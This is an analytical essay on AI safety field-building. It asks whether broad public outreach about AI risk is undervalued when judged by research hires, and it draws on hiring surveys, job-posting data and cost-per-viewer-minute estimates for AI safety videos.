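# Broad outreach on AI risk as a source of policy staff, operations talent and public support

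## The argument that research hires are the wrong measure of outreach

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. The field is small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked in it full time in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025.

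Broad outreach communicates AI risk to the general public through videos, books, podcasts, advertising and open campaigns. The YouTube channel AI in Context is one example. Targeted recruitment, such as the research fellowship MATS, selects people and trains them for particular roles through fellowships, courses, headhunting or university groups.

Research hires are people who take jobs as technical researchers, who study how AI systems behave and how to keep them under control, or as governance researchers, who study which rules and institutions would help. Policy staff work in governments, legislatures and think tanks, where they draft rules and advise the officials who decide on them. Operations staff handle work such as finance, hiring, events and administration. Organizers, paid or unpaid, recruit and coordinate people for political or community action, and donors supply the money.

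Very few people who watch a video about AI risk become researchers, so a funder who judges broad outreach by research hires will conclude that most of it is a poor use of money. Some people in the field argue that this is the wrong measure, because outreach does more good by bringing in policy and operations staff and by increasing the number of voters who want regulation.

### From a view to a result

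A funnel is the sequence from first hearing of an issue to acting on it, with people dropping out at each stage. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. Suppose a video costs $200,000 and draws a million viewers. One percent of them, 10,000 people, subscribe to a newsletter. Two percent of the subscribers, 200 people, take an introductory course, and five percent of those, ten people, find jobs in AI safety, three as researchers and seven in policy or operations. Another 500 subscribers write to their legislators, and 100 give money.

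Some of this would have happened without the video, so its counterfactual effect is only the remainder. Suppose that two of the three researchers and four of the seven others would have entered the field anyway, through a friend or a university group. That leaves one research hire and three other hires. A funder who counts only research hires would put the cost at $200,000 per hire. Counting all four hires lowers the cost to $50,000 each, but neither figure includes the letters or the donations.

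BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work in the field full time. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. The gain also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If a decent runner-up was available, the gain is only the difference between the two candidates, though 80,000 Hours thinks that difference is often large.

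### Why the field kept to experts

For years the field mostly chose to avoid the public. Part of the reasoning came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that supplied much of early AI safety's money and talent. A 2017 post, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism distrusted the mass media. It graded channels by how many ideas they can convey, in how much depth, with how much feedback, and how well the setting suits changing one's mind. A long conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails all four. The cautionary example was "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking well-paid work and donating the pay. A 15-page philosophy paper had set out the idea, but newspaper readers got it as "Join Wall Street. Save the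 world."

The post also drew on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which people differ in how much they know about an idea and how much they like it. Under certain assumptions, making people aware of the idea without making them sympathetic to it gains some followers now but reduces the number who will ever support it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* drew the practical lesson that more work should be done in person, locally and in nuanced research. All of this was about effective altruism rather than AI, and the fidelity argument rested on examples and plausibility, not measurement.

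AI added a worry of its own, that publicity might start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in a publication that covers AI, gives the example of Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which spread concern about extinction and also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Many people simply assumed that outsiders would not follow the argument. *The social alignment problem* is a first-person account of that assumption failing: its author had avoided the subject with non-technical friends, finally raised it, and found that they agreed at once. (Friends are a kind sample.)

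Private access also got results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insiders' approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay parts of the Act. Some insiders had their own doubts. According to Transformer, insularity was among the mistakes that the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) complained of most.

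Research hires became the natural measure of outreach in these years, and a sensible one for the outreach of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit and one of the field's oldest organizations, had aimed its outreach at technical audiences, which its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes as "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work". Counting how many went on to do such work showed whether the outreach was achieving its aim.

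Status may then have kept research hires in place as the measure of outreach. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, puts US AI governance at about 3.6 researchers per advocate and complains that there is "no h-index for minds changed" (the h-index is a standard score for a scientist's publications). Research is also safer to fund, because when it fails it usually just wastes effort, whereas advocacy can backfire. The author runs an advocacy organization and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The complaint is also about prestige and staffing, so it is only indirect evidence of how funders evaluate a video.

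### The turn to the public

A few people anticipated the surge of interest that ChatGPT brought. One contributor to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a 2023 discussion, had cut back on technical work the year before to write for outsiders because they expected it.

MIRI changed direction most sharply. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 it switched to making such systems safe. By the end of 2020 its leaders had largely given up on the research program they had begun in 2017. MIRI says it changed its mind about the public in 2023 because its hope for a technical solution in time had fallen further, and because ordinary people and officials were responding better than it had expected. That March, an article in *TIME* in which its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called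 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI now ranked policy and communications above research, and its communications work was meant to support policy.

MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 named policymakers and their staff as the main audience. MIRI judged that reaching only them would be "expensive and probably insufficient", because some cannot check the claims themselves and rely on advisers, and because elected policymakers want to please their constituents. The strategy also included a funnel of sorts, in which a person hears about the risk on a talk show, looks up a website or a book, then subscribes and keeps getting reminders. This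 funnel does not lead to a job. MIRI asked its readers to talk to friends and family and to vote with AI risk in mind, and it left protests to other groups.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the two drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had credited the book with a valuable effect on their thinking, but said it was early to judge the impact with confidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January. None of these results is a research hire. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. For 2026, MIRI projected $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3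 million for research, and it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

In November 2026 MIRI turned to advertising, with a film intended for cinemas, outdoor advertisements in New York and a website, *Do not accept*, that lists what AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objects that the film never defines superintelligence and gives no reason why it would threaten anyone, which repeats the fidelity worry from nine years earlier.

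### The argument, premise by premise

1. Research needs rare skills, and mass audiences seldom have them. Asking working researchers how they first met the subject would test this. If hardly any of the best ones name a video or a popular book, the premise holds. It is less safe than it looks, because a tiny share of several million viewers can still be a fair number of people, and 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, meaning that the top performers produce far more than their peers. A handful of exceptional researchers from a mass audience would be enough to sink it.

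2. Other roles, and political support most of all, draw on far more people. Any citizen can vote or write to a legislator, and every large city has accountants and event managers. (That such staff are scarcer than researchers is a separate claim, about demand.) Hiring records could confirm the premise by showing policy and operations staff who came from ordinary careers after meeting the issue in public. If employers keep turning such applicants away for knowing too little about AI, or if concerned viewers never do anything about their concern, the pool is large only on paper.

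3. These results are valuable. For a hire, the evidence is what that person did that the runner-up would not have done. For political support, it is a vote, an amendment or an enforcement decision that went differently because of public pressure. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has tried to put a number on political will: *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites his tentative estimate that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since narrowed the gap. Even at face value the estimate prices the agreement and leaves open how much of one a million views can buy. The premise fails if public concern changes no decisions, or changes them for the worse, as the commentator Anton Leicht fears a popular movement would.

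4. Evaluations leave these results out. This is the easiest premise to check, since it needs only a reading of grant decisions and impact reports. In its strong form it is already doubtful: the BlueDot estimate counts full-time AI safety roles without limiting them to research. A weaker form, that evaluators count careers of every kind and miss voters, donors and volunteers, looks more plausible to me than the strong one would suggest, and funders who credit political effects informally would weaken even that.

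5. So evaluations undervalue broad outreach. This follows if the missing results are real, come from the outreach and outweigh any harm it does. The test is to redo an evaluation with everything in it and see whether the outreach projects climb the ranking. A higher value does not yet mean that outreach deserves more money, because that depends on what else the money could do.

### The case for targeted methods

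A funder could accept every premise of this argument and still fund fellowships and meetings instead. Those also produce policy staff, operations staff and political support, and may do so for less money. Counting these results would raise the measured value of a policy fellowship whose alumni go to work for legislators, as well as that of a video.

For staff the case is fairly direct. A fellowship picks people who already have most of the skills and spends nothing on the rest of the million. The think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours, so in that corner awareness was hardly the constraint. (The same organization heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job running the fellowship. Wider publicity might have helped there, or a better headhunter.)

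*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by CeSIA's head, describes two mostly independent funnels for building political support. One moves policymakers from awareness of the problem to championing it, and the other uses public pressure to make inaction politically damaging. The essay does not say which matters more, but it calls for work on the first, among the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world. By the author's estimate, most of them have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay rejects research as the measure of outreach and proposes "minds moved" instead, but the work it recommends is meeting with policymakers. It also cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a small effect for a method far more personal than a video.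 Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented along similar lines in a note to the MIRI update, arguing that stronger technical research aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies was a more critical gap than public communication.

Defenders of broad outreach have a stronger answer when the goal is public support than when it is staff. Fellowships can't create a constituency, meaning a group of voters organized or motivated enough on an issue for politicians to take account of them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in any case and that the constituencies that take part will shape what it passes. On this view, a meeting with a senator goes better when the senator's voters have already raised the subject.

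Comparing the two approaches requires knowing how much money each needs to produce one more of the same result, defined the same way, such as a policy hire or a legislator who changes position. Outside events make this harder to measure because they can raise a campaign's figures. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Any campaign running that month would have seen its figures rise. The two methods also reach some of the same people. Someone may watch a video, take a course a year later and then win a fellowship. Crediting only the fellowship makes the video look worthless, while giving both full credit counts one person twice. The choice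 of how to divide credit can therefore reverse the ranking. A cleaner check would be to run a campaign in some cities and not in others, and compare how many fellowship applicants come from each group.

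## Which roles and resources are scarce

The figure of $50,000 per hire in the video example counts one researcher and three other recruits equally. That is right only if the field needs another researcher as much as it needs another policy adviser or event manager. Economists use "marginal value" to mean the value of one more of something, given how much there already is. Even if research is the most important work in AI safety, one more junior researcher may add very little.

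### Scarce people and scarce posts

When people are scarce, employers have money and an open post but can't find anyone good enough to fill it. A suitable newcomer then adds the whole value of the job. When posts are scarce, good candidates outnumber jobs, so the newcomer mostly displaces a runner-up, and money for salaries would help more than another applicant. (The runner-up may go on to fill an empty post elsewhere, in which case the field still gains a worker.)

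Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (2024) provides a rough dollar estimate of the difference. It covered 25 people attending a forum for leaders of effective altruism organizations, who said how much money would make up for hiring their second-choice candidate and how much would make up for leaving the role empty. The average answers were about $89,000 and $272,000 for a junior hire, and $455,000 and $1.45 million for a senior hire. On these figures, someone who fills a post that would have stayed empty is worth about three times as much as someone who displaces a runner-up. Using the junior figures, the video's four recruits are worth $355,000 if each displaced somebody and $1.09 million if none did.

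These prices are uncertain. The leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, their answers to questions like these typically differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and two of them wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. The ratio is probably a better guide than the amounts themselves.

### The complaint that training favors researchers

In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer argued that the field trains researchers while employers mostly need other people. He had spent about 30 hours on the question, including conversations with about two dozen people, and described his confidence as medium. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. Those three each accepted 2% of applicants or less, while research fellowships accepted under 5%.

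He thought this did damage well beyond the fellowships. People who win a place are more likely to stay in the field, so many of those who now run organizations or lobby governments were first selected for their research skills and are now using their second-best skill. A hypothetical applicant at the 94th percentile in research might narrowly miss a fellowship but be at the 99th percentile in government work. He also suspected that employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, which puts a career manager at a disadvantage even for a management job.

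An acceptance rate of 2% means 50 applicants for every place, so places are scarcer than people who have already heard about AI risk and want to work on it. A video that sends another thousand people to the same three fellowships would mostly increase the number of rejected applicants. This gives funders a reason to choose a fourth fellowship over an outreach campaign.

The number of applicants is a poor guide to how many could do the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, counts 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few met the basic requirements. More publicity helps a program with unfilled places only if it reaches people better suited to the work than those who already apply.

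The 2025 argument relied on the Rethink Priorities survey for evidence of what employers need. Respondents rated how valuable each skill would be to recruit for over the next five years, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media and public engagement also scored well, while many technical skills scored lower. Respondents disagreed about most skills but agreed more on leadership, policy and operations.

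This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The question concerned the whole effective altruism movement, and the same people would have given AI only about 27% of the movement's resources. The organizers had also chosen whom to invite with branding and funding decisions in mind, which may have made media skills look more important. A skill can also be valuable without being hard to find.

For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations which people they had the most trouble finding. They named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes doesn't report how many leaders named each, but none of the four is a research profile.

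### How many people, how many jobs

A September 2025 count estimated that there were about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. On those figures, non-technical work has grown much faster. But the non-technical total includes think tank researchers and government offices, and the organizations listed under advocacy have only 79 people between them. The count also classifies whole organizations rather than individual jobs, so an accountant at a technical institute counts as technical, and operations staff can't be counted separately. Its compiler worked from websites with the help of an AI search tool, and a member of one research center listed at 10 people replied that the correct number was about 18. Even an exact count of staff wouldn't measure vacancies.

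Job advertisements are a closer measure of demand. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyzes AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. The board labels each posting with one or more main skills, so the shares of postings for each skill add up to more than 100%.

| Skill | All postings | Leadership postings (349) |
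|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 2.9% |
| Operations | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |

The operations figure is somewhat too high because the label included strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction brings the overall share to about 15%. Outreach skills appear in 6.9% of all postings but in 21% of those from nonprofits.

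Employers advertise for research more than for any other skill, and nearly half of the policy postings ask for it too. The field still needs researchers, despite the complaint about training, but fellowships are more concentrated in research than job postings are. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and around 300 fellows of other kinds. Close to nine in ten fellows are therefore training in research, a skill that fewer than half of the postings mention. This comparison slightly exaggerates the imbalance, because people such as accountants and lobbyists learn their trades without a fellowship.

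Job postings are also an incomplete measure of scarcity. A job that takes a week to fill counts the same as one that stays open for a year, and many senior jobs are never advertised publicly.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that program managers, operators, chiefs of staff and founders are the hardest people to find. In their experience, a research post often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who are competent, committed to the mission and well informed about the field. This is the clearest statement that the field is short of people rather than posts. Their evidence is their own hiring and anecdotes from organizations they don't name, and they wrote the piece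 to announce a training program for generalists.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports both plentiful applicants and unfilled jobs, based on 25 interviews in 2026, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people on the hiring side. One organization had 670 applications for a single special projects job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet jobs stayed empty for months, and some employers said they preferred a vacancy to the wrong person. A senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented. But if even a few employers turn away 20 plausible candidates and then report a shortage, their hiring decisions cause part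 of that shortage, and outreach will not fix that part.

Employers do have reasons for caution, because the number of applications is a poor guide to how many people could do the job. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Applicants also use AI to tailor their résumés, and one recruiter met people who could not talk about the experience they had listed.

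The usual channels also miss some good candidates. In an advert for jobs on its own headhunting team, 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that roughly half of the people hired for the roles it runs searches for were never in its database. Broad outreach might bring more such people to recruiters' notice, though the figure does not show how these people came to be hired.

Topaz and colleagues divide operations work into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations, such as finance, law and human resources, need professional training but little knowledge of AI. An organization can hire an accountant who has never thought about AI risk, so making more accountants worry about it adds very little. Soft operations, such as running a fellowship or choosing which projects to support, require judgment about the field. A newcomer who cares about AI risk is more valuable in these roles, provided they can learn what else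 the job requires.

People disagree about how long newcomers take to get up to speed. An operations worker at a think tank told Topaz and colleagues that a good program manager can do it in any field in two or three weeks. One of them replied that in AI safety it can take months and often fails, because newcomers start with wrong ideas about the priorities. If the think tank worker is right, motivation is the scarce resource for these jobs, and a good video can supply it. If the reply is right, training is scarce, and a campaign without a course will produce applicants whom employers reject.

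### Replies from people who hire

The 2025 complaint drew objections, some from people with long experience of hiring. One said he would rather hire a researcher who had moved into management than a manager with an MBA who came to AI safety late, because he could teach a technical person to manage adequately but could not teach a manager enough to set technical priorities. A mathematician with a civil service background agreed, and had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization, all of whom dropped out.

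The leadership postings count against this as a general rule, since only 8.6% of them list research among the main skills, though employers may take some technical understanding for granted. The objection is strongest for managers who choose between research projects, but even there, moving senior researchers into general management worsens a shortage. MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, found that technical organizations are held back above all by a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, even where there is money for more. As *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out, a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so some of this management work could go to people who would never have led their own research.

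The same hiring manager objected that plenty of effort already goes into training policy people. He is right about the number of programs. The complaint's figure of three non-research fellowships looks low compared with the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships in the later review. Those programs probably train several hundred fellows a year. Much of the gap comes from whether a fellowship in governance research is counted as research.

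More fellows have not ended the shortage, because employers need people with experience. In the MATS interviews, the main gap on the governance side was direct experience of government. Technically strong candidates often did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy, which people learn mostly by working in government. MATS spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, but Barnes found the same lack of policy experience and adds that one to three years of it is plenty. A legislative aide who becomes concerned about AI is therefore much more useful to these employers than a student who does. Citizenship rules, security clearances and the need to live in Washington or Brussels shrink the pool further. The review found almost nothing published on what else policy organizations want.

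One commenter also objected that weak operations work can do real damage to an organization, whereas weak research mostly wastes a mentor's time, which may be why employers won't take beginners. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the harm from bad hires with the harm from vacancies. The leaders in the Rethink Priorities survey put the value of a second-choice hire over no hire at about $190,000 for a junior post and nearly $1 million for a senior one, which suggests that vacancies are expensive. But a second-choice candidate who has passed a hiring round is hardly a beginner. According to the review, employers looking for senior operations staff mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who do not share the mission. If so, a campaign helps operations most by persuading people in mid-career, and a video's view count doesn't show how many of them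 it reached.

The evidence supports giving extra weight to recruits who already have policy or management experience and to senior researchers, but not to all non-research hires. Graduates who want "something in operations" but have no particular skill are about as plentiful as graduates who want to do research.

### Money and the people who give it out

Outreach can also bring in donors, which research counts leave out, so it matters whether money is scarce too. Organizations at the 2024 forum said they could use another $86 million in the following year before the extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as their existing work, though few organizations would give a low figure when asked that question. Topaz and colleagues, by contrast, think the constraint is people, not money or ideas.

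Part of the explanation is that very few people distribute the money. The talent review cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and that they pass over promising proposals because they lack time. According to the review, probably well over half of the money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Projects that this foundation can't support, including some grassroots groups, may be short of money while others are short of staff.

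According to the review, a stock market listing by Anthropic is likely to bring in more money than the field is ready to manage. Salaries would be easier to pay, suitable people harder to find, and recruiting them more valuable. An ordinary donor's gift would matter less, except to groups that the big funders avoid.

Respondents to the forum survey also rated the value of having someone do excellent outreach to different audiences, with students at the top 20 universities set at 1. The median ratings were 7.5 for wealthy individuals, 5.5 for sympathetic media and 5 for current policymakers. Some respondents worked in fundraising or communications, which Rethink Priorities warns may have influenced the results. Two of these three audiences are small groups that a person can approach directly, so the ranking supports meetings at least as much as videos.

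The leaders also estimated how many people would have to learn about effective altruism from something like a long magazine article to be worth as much as 1,000 new committed members, if none of those readers ever joined. The median answer was a million, which makes one committed member worth 1,000 readers. The published summary gives 10,000, which looks like an arithmetic error. The estimate was a hurried guess about effective altruism rather than AI risk, but it shows that these leaders saw some value in informed readers even when no career came of it.

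### AI's growing share of research

AI now does part of the work that junior researchers used to do, and the organizations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept bad code that someone then has to rewrite. Most of the technical organizations expected researchers who open up new lines of work to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the work of running experiments day to day. Demand was also growing for people who manage projects across organizations or turn technical findings into policy.

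Topaz and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other work, and 80,000 Hours expects social and entrepreneurial skills to become more valuable as AI advances. Both run or promote programs for people whose skills would gain value if these forecasts are right. Neither says much about routine operations such as bookkeeping and scheduling, which AI can also take over.

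This will probably make junior research hires even less valuable and experienced people on both sides of the divide more valuable. But senior researchers start out as junior ones, so a research field that stops hiring beginners will later have fewer people who can supervise. These are employers' forecasts of their own needs, and they could be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition of its report had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the broad direction had been right.

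## What reach costs and how to weigh a view

The video in the opening example cost $200,000 and drew a million viewers, or 20 cents a view. Real videos can be far cheaper. AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, paid about 2 cents a view for its first documentary and 6 cents for its second. But cost per view counts ten seconds of watching the same as an hour, and a twelve-year-old the same as a congressional aide.

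### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to take both into account. Chen works at Manifund, a platform through which donors fund charitable projects, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. Manifund had funded AI safety videos and was considering funding more. The two wanted something like the public estimates that GiveWell makes for global health charities, with a spreadsheet in which readers could put their own values. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

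Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Multiplying the six factors and dividing by the cost in dollars gives the figure for comparing channels. The first three factors give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are weights. Some creators supplied their own watch minutes. For the rest, a script collected the views and length of every video, and Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of each one.

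- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and most channels should fall between 1 and 10, though an audience made up only of the US president might deserve a billion. Abramovitch set these weights by judgment, with income as a rough guide: output per person in the US is about seven times the world average.
- Qf is fidelity, meaning how important the message is and how well it gets across. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first AI safety YouTubers. If one minute of Miles is worth two minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.5. Abramovitch watched much of the material himself and gave nobody else more than 0.5.
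- Qm is the alignment of the message with what the funder wants to spread, from −1 to 1. In the authors' example, a funder who most wants people to change careers, and cares half as much about pausing AI, gives a video calling for a pause 0.5.

Costs include the market value of the creator's time, even if nobody paid for it. Abramovitch argued that otherwise a creator could look cheap just by going without a salary for a while. Advertising and sponsorship income offsets these costs.

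Miles's channel illustrates the calculation. He had received about $300,000 from a grantmaker over three years and had been making videos for about ten years, so Abramovitch and Chen assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. They used a script to estimate his watch time at 31.6 million minutes, which is 31.6 minutes per dollar. They weighted his audience at 12 and the other two factors at 1, so a dollar bought about 380 quality-adjusted minutes.

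Miles replied that he thought his funding totaled only about $300,000, that his channel had 46.4 million minutes of watch time, and that his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, added an estimated 97 million. Those figures give about 480 minutes per dollar before any weighting, fifteen times the original estimate. The script's error in measuring his channel accounts for only a factor of about 1.5. The rest depends on whether to include the cost of his unpaid years, as Chen said the $1 million was meant to do, and whether to credit him for videos on a channel whose own costs are left out.

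Good channels delivered roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, according to Abramovitch and Chen. They calculated that a dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the world's average wage to watch, and about 8 if spent promoting an existing video on YouTube. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 after tripling the figure for its mostly American audience. The first two comparisons have no audience weight, so the weighting explains part of the videos' lead, but not all of it. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised a fellowship for video creators with an unweighted figure of about 120 minutes per dollar.

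These figures are all averages over past spending, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar will buy. A list of established channels also leaves out the creators who tried and found no audience.

### Whose attention counts

The audience weight is an average over all viewers, so a small group can dominate it. Suppose 11 of every 1,000 people who watch Miles could become safety researchers, and a funder counts each of them as 1,000 and everyone else as 1. The average is then 12, the weight Abramovitch chose. Now suppose a second funder cares about American politics and counts each US voter as 5 and everyone else as 1. If 300 of the 1,000 viewers are US voters, the average drops to 2.2, and a dollar spent on Miles buys 70 quality-adjusted minutes instead of 380.

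The first AI in Context documentary delivered about 525 minutes of watch time per dollar, and Abramovitch gave the channel a fidelity score of 0.5. Suppose that of every 1,000 viewers, one could become a researcher and 500 are US voters. With a message weight of 1 for both groups, the results per dollar are as follows.

| How the funder weights viewers | Robert Miles | AI in Context documentary |
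|---|---|---|
| Each likely researcher counts as 1,000 | 380 | 520 |
| Each likely researcher counts as 10,000 | 3,500 | 2,900 |
| Each US voter counts as 5 | 70 | 790 |

The watch time and costs are the same in every row. The documentary goes from slightly worse than Miles to eleven times better because the funder has changed their mind about which viewers matter. The audience shares are invented, and comparing one hit with a decade of work puts Miles at a disadvantage. Officials have an even larger effect. If one in every 10,000 viewers were a legislative aide, and the funder counted that aide as 10,000 people, the documentary's last figure would rise from 790 to about 1,050. YouTube's statistics can't show whether any legislative aides watched.

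The published weights favor researchers. Abramovitch wrote that he wanted some bias toward people in computer science and mathematics. He also raised Miles's weight after he asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, though a group of congressional aides might have named someone else. Three of the people he asked said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, so this weight on attention already partly reflects a small number of hires.

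Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos for YouTube and TikTok, objected that people name Miles first because he started first, which is little evidence of who watches him now. Trazzi also disputed the scores he was given. Abramovitch's three weights for Trazzi's YouTube channel multiplied to 0.2, while Trazzi's own multiplied to 2.7. Creators have an obvious interest in higher weights, but Neel Nanda, a researcher with no channel in the ranking, also thought 0.2 was unreasonably low. If two people who know the material can choose weights that differ by a factor of 13, a channel that scores twice as high as another has not clearly done better.

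Chen said he expected people to disagree about quality and wanted them to enter their own numbers. He was more confident in the ranking of channels than in the value of one quality-adjusted minute. His confidence in the ranking is reasonable for funders with the same aims, but the table shows that even the ranking can change when the aims differ.

### Watching and acting

The formula counts one person watching for an hour the same as sixty people watching for a minute each. In the comments on the estimate, Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, although the second option adds up to more minutes. Michael Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, while AI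 in Context had 36 and Miles had 7. Combining the two rankings with a geometric mean put AI in Context first and TikTok fifth.

Abramovitch replied that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. He would choose five or six million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes, and he asked when anyone had last taken action because of a clip under a minute long. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, supported him by noting that a short clip earns between a tenth and a hundredth as much advertising money per view as a long video. But Spartz's own long videos are evidence against Abramovitch's claim. A 40-minute one earned about $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one about $4, so four times the length brought in less than twice as much per view. Also, advertisers pay to reach customers, who may differ from voters and future policy staff.

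How much to discount for length probably depends on what a funder wants to achieve. Chen thought short videos were relatively better at introducing people to the subject and worse at persuading them to act or informing people already in the field. So a funder who wants more voters to have heard of AI risk has reason to prefer a ranking closer to Dickens's, while one who wants career changes has reason to stay closer to the original.

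A more serious objection is that viewer-minutes don't measure what the videos achieve. One commenter compared them to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. Martin Percy, who makes interactive training videos, suggested that the post should have asked about the cost per view, because YouTube doesn't record whether anyone understood a video or changed their mind. Abramovitch agreed that he was trying to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to government. But he defended minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement, noting that people often spend one to three years with effective altruism's material before making a big career change.

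This defense works better for careers than for politics, because writing to a legislator takes a few minutes rather than years of preparation. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) pointed to a small channel's video that did little except urge viewers to email their representatives. It produced more emails than a video with about 18 times as many views. He proposed keeping the three quality weights but replacing minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. On that measure, a channel missing from the original list would come first.

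Counting actions has its own fault, which Trazzi acknowledged. A video may be the first step in a career change that happens years later, and a count of clicks in the first month would miss it. Actions also differ in value, so comparing 2,000 emails with one new policy adviser requires a judgment about how much each is worth.

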